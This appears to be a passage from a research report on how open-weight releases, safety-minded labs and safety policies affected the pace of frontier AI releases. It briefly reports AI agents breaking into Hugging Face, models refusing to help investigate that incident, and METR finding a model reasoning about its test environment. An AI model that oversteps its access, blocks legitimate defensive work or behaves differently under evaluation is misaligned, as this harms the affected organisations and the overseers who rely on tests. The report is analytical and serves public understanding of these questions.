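Two companies are a tiny sample, and they differed in much more than their leaders. xAI started later and had to catch up, which is a reason to rush under any legal form. It also had no equivalent of Anthropic's Trust, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a trust would have helped. But Anthropic's own history also suggests that leaders matter more than legal form. Its legal form was the same when it held Claude back in 2022, released Claude 3 and restricted Mythos Preview, and its leaders' views of the danger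 and of their rivals better explain each decision.

The Trust will face a clearer test when those leaders leave. The founders lose their special share after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the company that holds it. The board will then be divided into three groups of directors with three-year terms, which makes it harder for impatient investors to replace them quickly. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trustees to be in charge from then on. Anthropic's caution would depend on the people the trustees chose, much as it now depends on the founders.

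## Do open-weight releases speed up or slow down the closed labs?

Open-weight models have probably forced closed labs to charge less for their cheaper products. Cases where an open-weight model led a closed lab to release a frontier model earlier or later are much harder to find. In theory, an open rival gives closed labs reasons both to hurry and to slow down, and the strength of those reasons depends partly on how soon an open model can match a closed one.

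### How far behind are open models?

Estimates from 2026 of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier range from four to ten months. Epoch AI compared models on its general capability index in May, and its research list, *Open-weight models*, includes an October comparison of cyber skills. In July, the UK AI Security Institute published its own cyber tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* That month, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

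| Estimate | What it covers | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General capability | The best available each day | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber skills | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July | Cyber skills | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July | General capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Cyber skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |

Estimates of the gap vary partly because they define catching up differently. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model passes if it beats the leading model in just 5% of the reruns that Epoch AI uses to estimate uncertainty. If the open model must score higher outright, the gap grows from four months to six.

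The lag between open and closed models also depends on the type of task. On AISI's 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them.

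Across 17 benchmarks, open models appear to trail closed ones by about 8–10 months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, and by 4–6 months on public ones. Developers can train on public questions or similar tasks, and open developers seem to do this more. The private figure may be somewhat too high, though, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, where faulty set-ups can lower their scores.

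Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of 6–10 months on cyber skills for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, and it has since narrowed. Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from an average of three months for 2023–2025 to four in 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time open models take to catch up halves with each new era of AI. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the era of AI agents.

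That comparison is less favourable to open models than it looks, because the closed labs sped up as well. The leading labs released a model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. So although the time open models took to catch up fell from 8.5 months to 4.8, the number of closed releases in that time rose from about two to nearly three.

All these estimates measure the gap from a closed model's release, so they miss the time the finished model spends inside the lab. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5. Suppose a closed lab finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and an open developer finishes an equal model in September and publishes it at once. The public sees a gap of four months,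 but the developers are eight months apart. Closed labs may also have better models that they never release. The public gap matters to customers, but the gap between developers is a better measure of who is ahead.

### How an open rival could change a closed lab's timing

One way open-weight releases affect the pace of closed labs is by shortening the time a lab can charge a high price for a model. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, where customers can easily switch models. After a four-week launch period, a typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue in 12 weeks and about 96% in a year. Newer models from rival developers take about four fifths of the lost share.

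By the time an open model typically catches up, then, a closed model has lost about half its share. Other closed labs probably cause most of that early loss, though a cheap open model can take customers even if it is less capable. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that open models' share of one marketplace rises and falls with their relative price and capability, which suggests that open and closed models compete.

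A lab's revenue also falls less than its market share. The OpenRouter market grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year, and the median frontier model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than before. This somewhat weakens Ball's argument that a lab has only a few months to recover its training costs.

Even if an open rival shortens the profitable period, a lab may have no more reason to release a finished model early. Suppose a model earns an extra $10 million a week for 20 weeks, until a competitor matches it. A four-week delay costs $40 million out of $200 million. If an open model arrives after 10 weeks instead, the same delay still costs $40 million, now out of $100 million. A lab that was barely covering its training costs might rush the release, but a richer one would lose no more by waiting than before. If the open model also pushes down prices during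 those 10 weeks, the delay costs less. The lab does have more reason to start on its next model, since only a better one will restore the high price.

Open releases can also spread techniques, but they seem to help people building on existing models more than the labs at the frontier. Volunteers quickly improved Stable Diffusion, an open image generator from 2022, and Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* describes early attempts to shrink it enough to run on a phone. But openly published equivalents of GPT-3 arrived more than two years after the original, when Google and DeepMind already had better models. Cloutier and colleagues describe knowledge flowing mostly from frontier labs to other developers, who work out what a lab did and copy it. An open model has to be close to the frontier before the closed labs can learn much from it.

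An open substitute can also make it pointless to withhold a model. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A lab that holds back a dangerous ability gains at most the length of that gap, which is four to seven months. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for only nine weeks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model, undermined that restriction sooner than any open model did.

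### What if every lab published everything?

Openness might also slow labs down by making it less valuable to reach a milestone first. Gan gives the clearest version of this argument: if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all N labs work from the same knowledge and reach each milestone on the same day.

1. **The contest disappears.** No lab can get ahead of the others, so each wins the prize with probability 1/N however hard it works.
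2. **Extra research gains a lab less time.** If one lab does more research, it moves the shared frontier only one Nth as far as if all of them had. The lab gets paid sooner, but the gain is r/N instead of r, where r is the monthly discount rate.
3. **The danger shrinks in the same proportion.** The extra research raises the shared hazard by V/N, where V is the hazard that another month of delay would avoid.
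4. **The stopping point.** Each lab speeds up until V/N = r/N, so V = r.

This is the same condition as under a common rule, so each lab's threshold for accepting a month's delay falls from 8.3% to 0.25%. Publishing everything therefore slows the labs more than only removing the contest does. In Gan's three-lab example, average research falls to 0.06% of computing power instead of 0.33%. The result determines only the average, so one lab could spend 0.18% of its computing power on research while the other two spent none.

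Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of this ideal. They come late, which gives the publisher a head start. With Gan's figures, a lab that is four months ahead of two evenly matched rivals has about a 40% chance of winning, compared with 33% if it had no lead, so it still gains by hurrying. Labs also keep some research private, which gives them their own reason to speed up. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

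In 2026 the best models are closed, and most of the best open models come from trailing labs, many of them Chinese. The leading labs can read what these labs publish without sharing their own work, so they keep competing with one another.

Gan's formula for a race between closed labs fits this situation better. If an open developer joins three closed labs as a fourth competitor, the hurdle rises from 8.3% to 10.6%, and everyone goes faster. If its free models also reduce the value of winning, the hurdle falls, returning to 8.3% once that value has dropped by a little over a third.

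But this works only if open models reduce the prize for winning by a larger proportion than they reduce the labs' other business. If both shrink in the same proportion, the hurdle stays at 10.6%. If open models mainly reduce the other business, being first matters relatively more and the race gets even faster.

Open developers also may not stay open. Most of the leading ones are companies, and *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness as a competitive choice that can cut costs or attract price-sensitive customers. A company that releases models openly for those reasons may stop when they no longer apply.

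### Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2's waiting list

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, and let people in gradually from a waiting list. On 22 August the start-up Stability AI and its partners published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which did much the same job on a home computer. OpenAI dropped the waiting list 37 days later.

Stable Diffusion may have led OpenAI to end its waiting list sooner, but nobody has shown that it did. The timing suggests that OpenAI saw little point in a staged release once anyone could download a substitute. OpenAI's stated reason was that it had learned from early users and improved its safety systems. It had already started inviting a million people from the list in July, before Stable Diffusion came out, and Midjourney, a closed rival, had opened to the public that month.

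OpenAI had helped create this competition. In late 2021 and early 2022, independent developers began making art by combining image generators with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches text to pictures, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *An OpenAI Story*.

OpenAI's leaders were paying attention to Stability. Three days after the waiting list ended, Altman emailed the board to propose releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on ordinary computers, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought the release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out in Musk v. Altman.

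Altman, the chief executive of a lab controlled by a charity, saw openness partly as a way to hold back competitors. If the plan had worked, fewer labs might have joined the race, and in Gan's model a race with fewer labs is slower. But OpenAI did not publish another open-weight language model for almost three years, so the email is evidence only of what Altman wanted.

### Llama and Meta's change of policy

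Developers quickly built on LLaMA after its weights leaked in March 2023. Within about two months, Hugging Face had a chatbot based on a version of LLaMA that volunteers had fine-tuned. Meta published Llama 2 openly that July.

Llama probably did little to hurry the leading labs, because it was too far behind. Cloutier and colleagues scored models on four tests from the period, scaling each test so that the best result was 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already OpenAI's cheaper option, averaged 75.7, while the largest Llama 2 model averaged 39.9. No open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, more than a year after GPT-4.

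Giving models away cost Meta little, because it earns its money from advertising and was not selling access to them. Meta became more cautious about open releases as its ambitions grew. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model. In October it released another closed model, Muse Wonder, which Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, calls Meta's first model at the frontier alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three days later it published the weights of a different model, Muse Spark Open.

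Meta was most open when it was behind. If other companies behave the same way, open models will rarely be at the frontier, and Gan's result applies only if they are.

### DeepSeek R1 and "we will pull up some releases"

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published R1, an open reasoning model that was roughly level with OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (pieces of text), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its value between 24 and 27 January. Investors seem to have concluded that labs would need fewer chips.

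On 27 January Altman called R1 impressive and wrote, "we will pull up some releases." No other leader of a closed lab has said so plainly that an open model would bring releases forward. But Altman did not say which releases would move or by how much.

Four days later, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and made it available for free. It had announced the model in December with a target of late January, so R1 can't have moved that date by much. R1 may have had more to do with OpenAI's decision to make the model free. In April, OpenAI released o3 and delayed GPT-5 by a few months. OpenAI has never identified a major release that it brought forward because of R1.

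The Financial Times' sources on o3's hurried testing named three rivals that OpenAI was trying to keep up with. Only one of them, Meta, was mainly an open developer. The sources did not name DeepSeek.

R1 did not shrink the closed labs' market. Taboga finds that in the 18 months after R1's release, people used open and Chinese models much more, but they also used closed models more, and demand for AI chips did not fall. R1 may have made AI cheap enough for new uses, which would have left the closed labs with more revenue to compete for.

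### OpenAI's own open-weight model

R1 had a clearer effect on OpenAI's policy. At the end of January 2025, Altman said in a Reddit reply that Willison quotes that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing weights. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that the issue was not the company's highest priority. Two months later, OpenAI announced that it would publish an open-weight language model.

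OpenAI then delayed its open-weight model twice. In June, Altman postponed it until later in the summer because of an unexpected research result. On 11 July, a week before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests, saying that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were released. OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. It released the two gpt-oss models on 5 August.

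In this case openness slowed a release. OpenAI could have launched a closed model on schedule and fixed problems later, but it could not recall an open one after publishing the weights. The second delay lasted only about three weeks and did not hold back the frontier. On Epoch AI's index the larger gpt-oss model scored 141, slightly below the version of R1 that DeepSeek had published in May. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after gpt-oss, scored 150.

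### Kimi K3 and the price cuts of 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga calculates that running the index's tests with Kimi K3 cost 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but nearly four times as much as with Grok 4.5.

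Moonshot had a practical reason to give the weights away. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that within three days the company had stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. If other companies host the model, more people can use it than Moonshot could serve alone.

Kimi K3 seems to have alarmed investors in Moonshot's Chinese rivals most. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, fell 35% and those in MiniMax fell 17%. Contracts that bet on the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5% and 2%. Taboga warns against attributing these falls to Kimi K3 alone, because company results, a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran came at the same time.

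The closed labs soon charged less. On 30 July, three weeks after launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI cut the price of the model's cheapest version, Luna, by 80% and that of the middle version, Terra, by 20%. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a plan to raise the price of its mid-range Sonnet 5. Anthropic also launched Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes the two labs as fighting to keep customers who were switching to cheaper Chinese models.

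OpenAI credited its own engineering for the price cuts. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of the software that runs its models, which helped reduce the cost of serving them by 20% (quoted in Willison, 2026). That saving would explain Terra's price but not Luna's 80% cut, unless OpenAI had found much larger savings elsewhere. A lab without serious competition can also keep such savings as profit. Open models are therefore a likely cause of the cuts, along with the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

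Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not cut the price of Sol, its most capable version. If this pattern lasts, open models are reducing the labs' ordinary profits more than the reward for having the best model. In Gan's model, that would speed up the race. But one round of price cuts is weak evidence, and lower prices may attract enough new customers to make up for the lost margin.

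Taboga also says American labs responded to Kimi K3 by releasing products rapidly. The labs were already releasing models quickly. No lab can train a frontier model in a few weeks, so Kimi K3 could at most have changed the launch dates of models that were nearly finished.

### GLM-5.3 and the abilities closed labs withhold

The open developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested safeguards and gave selected security partners early access. Z.ai had made the model by further training GLM-5.2, and wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". It acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

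The delay was much shorter than Anthropic's nine weeks with Mythos Preview, and it was Z.ai's only chance to act. After that, defenders had to deal with whatever the model could do. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

Open models can also help defenders, partly because they refuse less often. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, American models refused to help with the investigation because of their safeguards, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model.

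Greg Brockman of OpenAI warned on 17 August that open models with strong hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with these models, so it benefits if people fear them. The risk varies a lot between models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint test by the American and British institutes in which Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. GLM-5.3 is closer to the closed models. By Z.ai's own figures, it scored 54% on the same benchmark, compared with 32% for Kimi K3 and 78% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

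The closed labs were still withholding capabilities that autumn, which suggests that open substitutes had not made doing so pointless. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities about a week after GLM-5.3's weights were due, and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. Open models were still six or seven months behind on cyber skills, so a closed lab could give defenders some extra time by restricting its best model.

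## Did founding safety-minded labs speed up the whole industry?

OpenAI probably brought capable chatbots to the public earlier than anyone else would have, perhaps by most of a year. Its earlier work on making language models larger may have mattered more, but that effect is much harder to estimate. Anthropic's effect on the pace is barely visible in the dates of particular releases, though some of its former staff think the effect has been large.

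### The charge

Much of the charge concerns scaling, the practice of improving a model by making it bigger. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves as its size, training data and computing power increase. Any lab could use these laws to estimate how much improvement its money would buy. Four of the researchers later co-founded Anthropic.

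The journalist Karen Hao reports in a book about OpenAI that Dario Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, while some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, which would give it time to make the model safe before less careful rivals caught up. But OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected developers in June 2020, and DeepMind responded by putting more resources into language models.

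Some critics therefore call Anthropic's founders moderate accelerationists who sped up AI while giving safety as the reason. These critics guess that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Hao's reporting gives this guess some support. She concludes that no other company or investor put unlimited sums into scaling until ChatGPT came out.

However, other companies were already building much larger models. In February 2020, before GPT-3, Microsoft announced a language model with 17 billion parameters, about 11 times as many as GPT-2. Google announced one with 540 billion in April 2022, three times the size of GPT-3 and seven months before ChatGPT. These models make it less likely that scaling would have been delayed by several years without OpenAI. They don't show that it would have happened as fast, because both companies may have been following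 OpenAI's example.

People worried about AI also gave the labs money and staff. Douglas (2026) points out in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work, made one of its biggest grants in return for a seat on OpenAI's board. The grant was $30 million over three years from 2017, more than a fifth of all the cash OpenAI raised as a non-profit. The money was important while OpenAI relied on donations, but much less so after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Some of the funder's staff later joined Anthropic, including Carlsmith, who explains the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

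Distrust of the existing labs has repeatedly led people to found new ones. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they did not want Google to build AGI first, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they distrusted Altman. In Gan's model, a race with more labs is faster. Spending at OpenAI and Anthropic rose steeply as the number of labs grew, which weakens the argument that extra labs could slow progress by splitting scarce researchers and chips and by reducing the profits investors can hope for.

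### Google before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence that a safety-minded lab sped up a rival comes from Google. In May 2021 Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, but did not release it to the public. The Wall Street Journal later reported that two of LaMDA's developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pushed for a release, and that executives refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both developers left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, a chatbot company. In August 2022 Google began letting small groups try LaMDA in a few narrow demonstrations.

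Reputation was another reason for waiting. Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told staff that the company had to move more cautiously than a start-up because it had more to lose if its chatbot gave people false information. Google then quickly changed course.

| Date | Event | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | 0 |
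| 21 December 2022 | The New York Times reports a "code red" at Google | 21 |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA | 68 |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens a waiting list for Bard in the US and Britain | 111 |
| 20 April 2023 | Google announces the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain | 141 |
| 6 December 2023 | Google launches Gemini, the merged lab's first major model | 371 |

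Google also became more willing to take risks. In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI. In April Bloomberg reported that the head of Google's AI principles team had overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard was not ready. Google said responsible AI was still a priority.

*OpenAI's Fault Lines* (Collins-Burke, 2025) reports that Helen Toner, while still on OpenAI's board, criticised ChatGPT for prompting competing firms to launch products without proper safety testing. She praised Anthropic's more cautious approach.

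Google, an ordinary company, held back its chatbot for 18 months, while OpenAI, which was controlled by a charity's board, released one that its outside directors had not heard about. This is the opposite of what we would expect if profit sped up deployment and charitable control slowed it down. Google's caution probably had a lot to do with profit. It earned most of its money from search advertising, and a chatbot that made things up could have damaged a business that people trusted for answers. OpenAI had no such business to protect. Anthropic was also holding back a chatbot, for different reasons. What each developer had to lose therefore seems to explain the release that set off the rush better than its legal form does.

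### How many months did ChatGPT save?

The acceleration caused by a release is the time between that release and the one that would otherwise have come first. A simple calculation needs three quantities:

- **L** is the lead over the next developer, in months.
- **p** is the chance that the next developer would have released its own model as soon as it had the same result.
- **D** is the number of months until somebody released such a model if the next developer chose to wait.

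The expected acceleration is then pL + (1 − p)D. The first term, the lead multiplied by the chance of a prompt release, equals the full acceleration only when the next developer is sure to release promptly. Using that term alone would be wrong because it implies that a more reluctant rival means less acceleration, whereas one lab's decision to release matters more if everyone else is waiting.

Suppose that somebody would have released a similar chatbot after 24 months even if the next developer held back. Varying the other two inputs gives these results:

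| Chance of prompt release | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 months | 13.2 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 18 months |
| 20% | 20 months | 21.6 months |

With an eager rival, the size of the lead matters a lot. With a reluctant one, tripling the lead adds less than two months.

OpenAI's rivals were only months behind it technically, as is often pointed out. Google opened Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT's release, including the time it took to turn LaMDA into a product, and Anthropic had already trained Claude. But this doesn't mean they would have launched within months if OpenAI hadn't launched first.

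The chance of a prompt release can be estimated from what rivals did with the models they already had. Google waited 18 months, which suggests a low figure, perhaps 20%. Other companies were less cautious, which points to a wait shorter than 24 months for the third input. Meta released its BlenderBot 3 chatbot to Americans online in August 2022, and Character.AI opened a public test version of its chatbot in September. In November Meta released Galactica, a model for scientists, but withdrew the demonstration after three days because it made up facts.

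None of these products alarmed Google as ChatGPT did. But with several companies trying, one would probably have released a convincing chatbot within a year or so. If the acceleration was four months in the case of a prompt release and 12 months otherwise, a 20% chance of prompt release gives about 10 months on average. A 50% chance gives eight months.

These estimates cover only when the public first got a capable chatbot. They leave out the surge of investment in AI that followed, which probably sped up later models too. They also treat rivals' progress as independent of OpenAI's, although Google and Meta had learned from GPT-3. If OpenAI's early scaling work was essential, the lead would be much longer.

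Even if safety-minded labs did speed up the industry, they may have done less harm than the amount of time involved suggests. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, has argued that slower progress would have left a "hardware overhang". Chips would have kept improving while labs used few of them, so a lab that later tried scaling could have made a sudden and disruptive leap. Christiano thought that avoiding this had probably done more good than the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed. But the supply of chips also responds to demand, which weakens his argument. Once labs wanted far more chips, Microsoft and other companies built more data centres and Nvidia increased production, so early scaling helped create more hardware as well as using up what already existed.

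### Claude 3 and the pressure on OpenAI

After Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, its critics disagreed about whether the company had broken a promise and whether the release had done more harm than good by making OpenAI hurry.

If OpenAI released its next model three months early in response to Claude 3, it would have to shorten some part of development. Cutting training would produce a worse model and defeat the purpose, so OpenAI would be more likely to cut safety testing or work on the product. People who defended Claude 3's release thought such a rush was unlikely, because the model was only modestly better than GPT-4 and probably contained no technique that OpenAI lacked. One defender estimated that, in the worst plausible case, leaked ideas would speed up progress by about three months.

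OpenAI's next releases mostly support the defenders. OpenAI released GPT-4o ten weeks after Claude 3, reportedly after rushing the safety tests. But the launch was one day before Google's annual developer conference, so Google was the more obvious target. GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025, 17 months after Claude 3. Nothing in those dates suggests that Claude 3 made OpenAI rush its next generation of models.

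Looking at one release at a time could miss pressure that builds up over years. Zarkesh (2026) makes this broader criticism in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. He led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for the company's existence. He believes Anthropic "significantly accelerated the AI race" by advancing the frontier itself, giving Chinese developers a model to copy from, and pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself.

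The evidence for these claims is uneven. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of copying from Claude, but a developer that could not copy Claude might have copied another lab's model. The claim about pressure on OpenAI fits the release data better. OpenAI and Anthropic sped up their major releases in the same year, while Google and DeepSeek mostly did not. The two labs may have pushed each other to move faster, though both also benefited from using AI to write code.

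Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from improving models to safety. But he worries about how the company justifies staying ahead. If Anthropic must lead because its rivals cannot be trusted, its staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of those rivals, even as the rivals come to share their concerns.

### Did rivals copy Anthropic's safety policy?

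Anthropic's main answer to the charge that it sped up the industry is that a careful lab at the frontier can raise everyone's standards, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". The best test of this is whether rivals copied its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published a similar policy in May 2024. Meta followed in February 2025, and xAI published a draft the same month.

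The order suggests that Anthropic influenced its closest rivals, but it was not the only influence. METR had helped develop the idea and promoted it to several labs. The British government asked leading developers for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Meta and xAI had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks by February 2025, which explains their timing better than Anthropic's example does.

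These policies can affect releases. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, which helps explain that model's delay in 2026. If OpenAI would have had no such framework without Anthropic, Anthropic deserves some credit for a delay at its largest rival. But that credit should be small, because OpenAI would have had other reasons to be careful after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

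Labs can also move towards one another's weaker rules. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its own escape clause, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. A lab sets a weaker example once its own policy depends on how others behave. In 2026, Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause.

### Does safety research need a frontier lab?

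Another reply is that some dangers appear only in very capable models, so researchers need access to such models to study them. For example, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment, which a much weaker model would not have done. But METR did not need to train its own frontier model to find this. Outside researchers can also study open-weight models, which are roughly four to ten months behind the best closed ones. A frontier lab's advantage is greatest for work that requires control over training or access to a model before release.

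Safety research can also speed up deployment. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and several colleagues published a method of training AI on people's choices between pairs of its outputs, with the aim of teaching AI systems what people prefer. OpenAI later used the method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT. Training a model to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests also makes it much easier to sell. Christiano has nonetheless defended the work as having little downside.

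### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, the founder of LawZero, asked safety-minded staff to quit the frontier labs in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio (2026) accepts that people inside have far more information and resources than the public. But he writes that the labs' safety efforts are "not sufficiently slowing a dangerous race", partly because they sometimes conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects each American company's claim that only it would deploy powerful AI morally. Bengio wrote that LawZero needed such staff, so he had an interest in persuading them to leave.

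Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains a move to METR and argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety.

The usual answer is that a lab will replace anyone who leaves. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that plenty of equally talented engineers want these jobs, and that a replacement would not care about the risk of extinction. Staff also have more influence over decisions than outsiders do. This applies the labs' own argument about rivals to individual employees, and it depends on the same facts. A lab may easily replace one engineer within a month, but it would struggle to replace fifty senior researchers who left together. Halberstadt agrees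 that coordinated resignations can have a lot of influence. He recommends that people state publicly, before taking such a job, what would make them quit.

Coxon's case gives some support to both sides. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that some of Coxon's key colleagues who had stayed said publicly that they shared his fear of a disastrous race. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown the same month. The resignation may have helped prompt that call, but the resignation probably carried more weight because people inside the company shared Coxon's fear.

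The blogger Scott Alexander has made the broadest case against quitting. He calls the opposing position SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he wants the most safety-minded companies to be ahead when AI becomes really dangerous, and he fears mass resignations would prevent that. Mowshowitz agrees that the world should prepare for a failed pause, but thinks people who resign and raise the alarm can help with that too.

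Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) objects that in practice this plan is the same as openly racing for dominance, because both require a lab that considers itself good to build dangerous AI as fast as possible. Alexander replied, in a passage quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree on one.

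The disagreement is largely about whether a leading lab would ever use its lead to slow down. Anthropic's nine-week delay with Mythos Preview is modest evidence that a lab might, but the company kept training new models in the meantime.

A lab could also stop frontier training without permanently giving up its position. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company halt its frontier training and move the staff to safety research and products, then resume if its rivals do not pause too. This would avoid the replacement problem because the company would keep its researchers and customers. However, Irving points out that the company's leaders would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether the pause was working.

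## Have these labs changed the laws and agreements that govern release?

Labs with a public mission have probably influenced the details of AI laws more than whether those laws passed. Legislators in California and New York approved bills that would have banned releases carrying an unreasonable risk of disaster, but the final rules mainly require labs to publish information. The US government has still delayed frontier models by using export controls and asking labs to wait.

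| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Opposed it | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed it | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Wanted compliance with federal or EU rules to count instead | Endorsed it | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step | Governor signed it in September 2025 |
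| New York's RAISE Act | Supported the final version | Criticised an early version, supported the final one | Preferred national rules | Governor signed a weaker version in December 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Lobbied to narrow it, later signed its code of practice | Signed the code | Refused to sign the code | In force since August 2024 |
| Federal bar on state AI laws | Asked for one | Opposed one without strong federal rules | Supported one | Not enacted |

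### State laws

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage.

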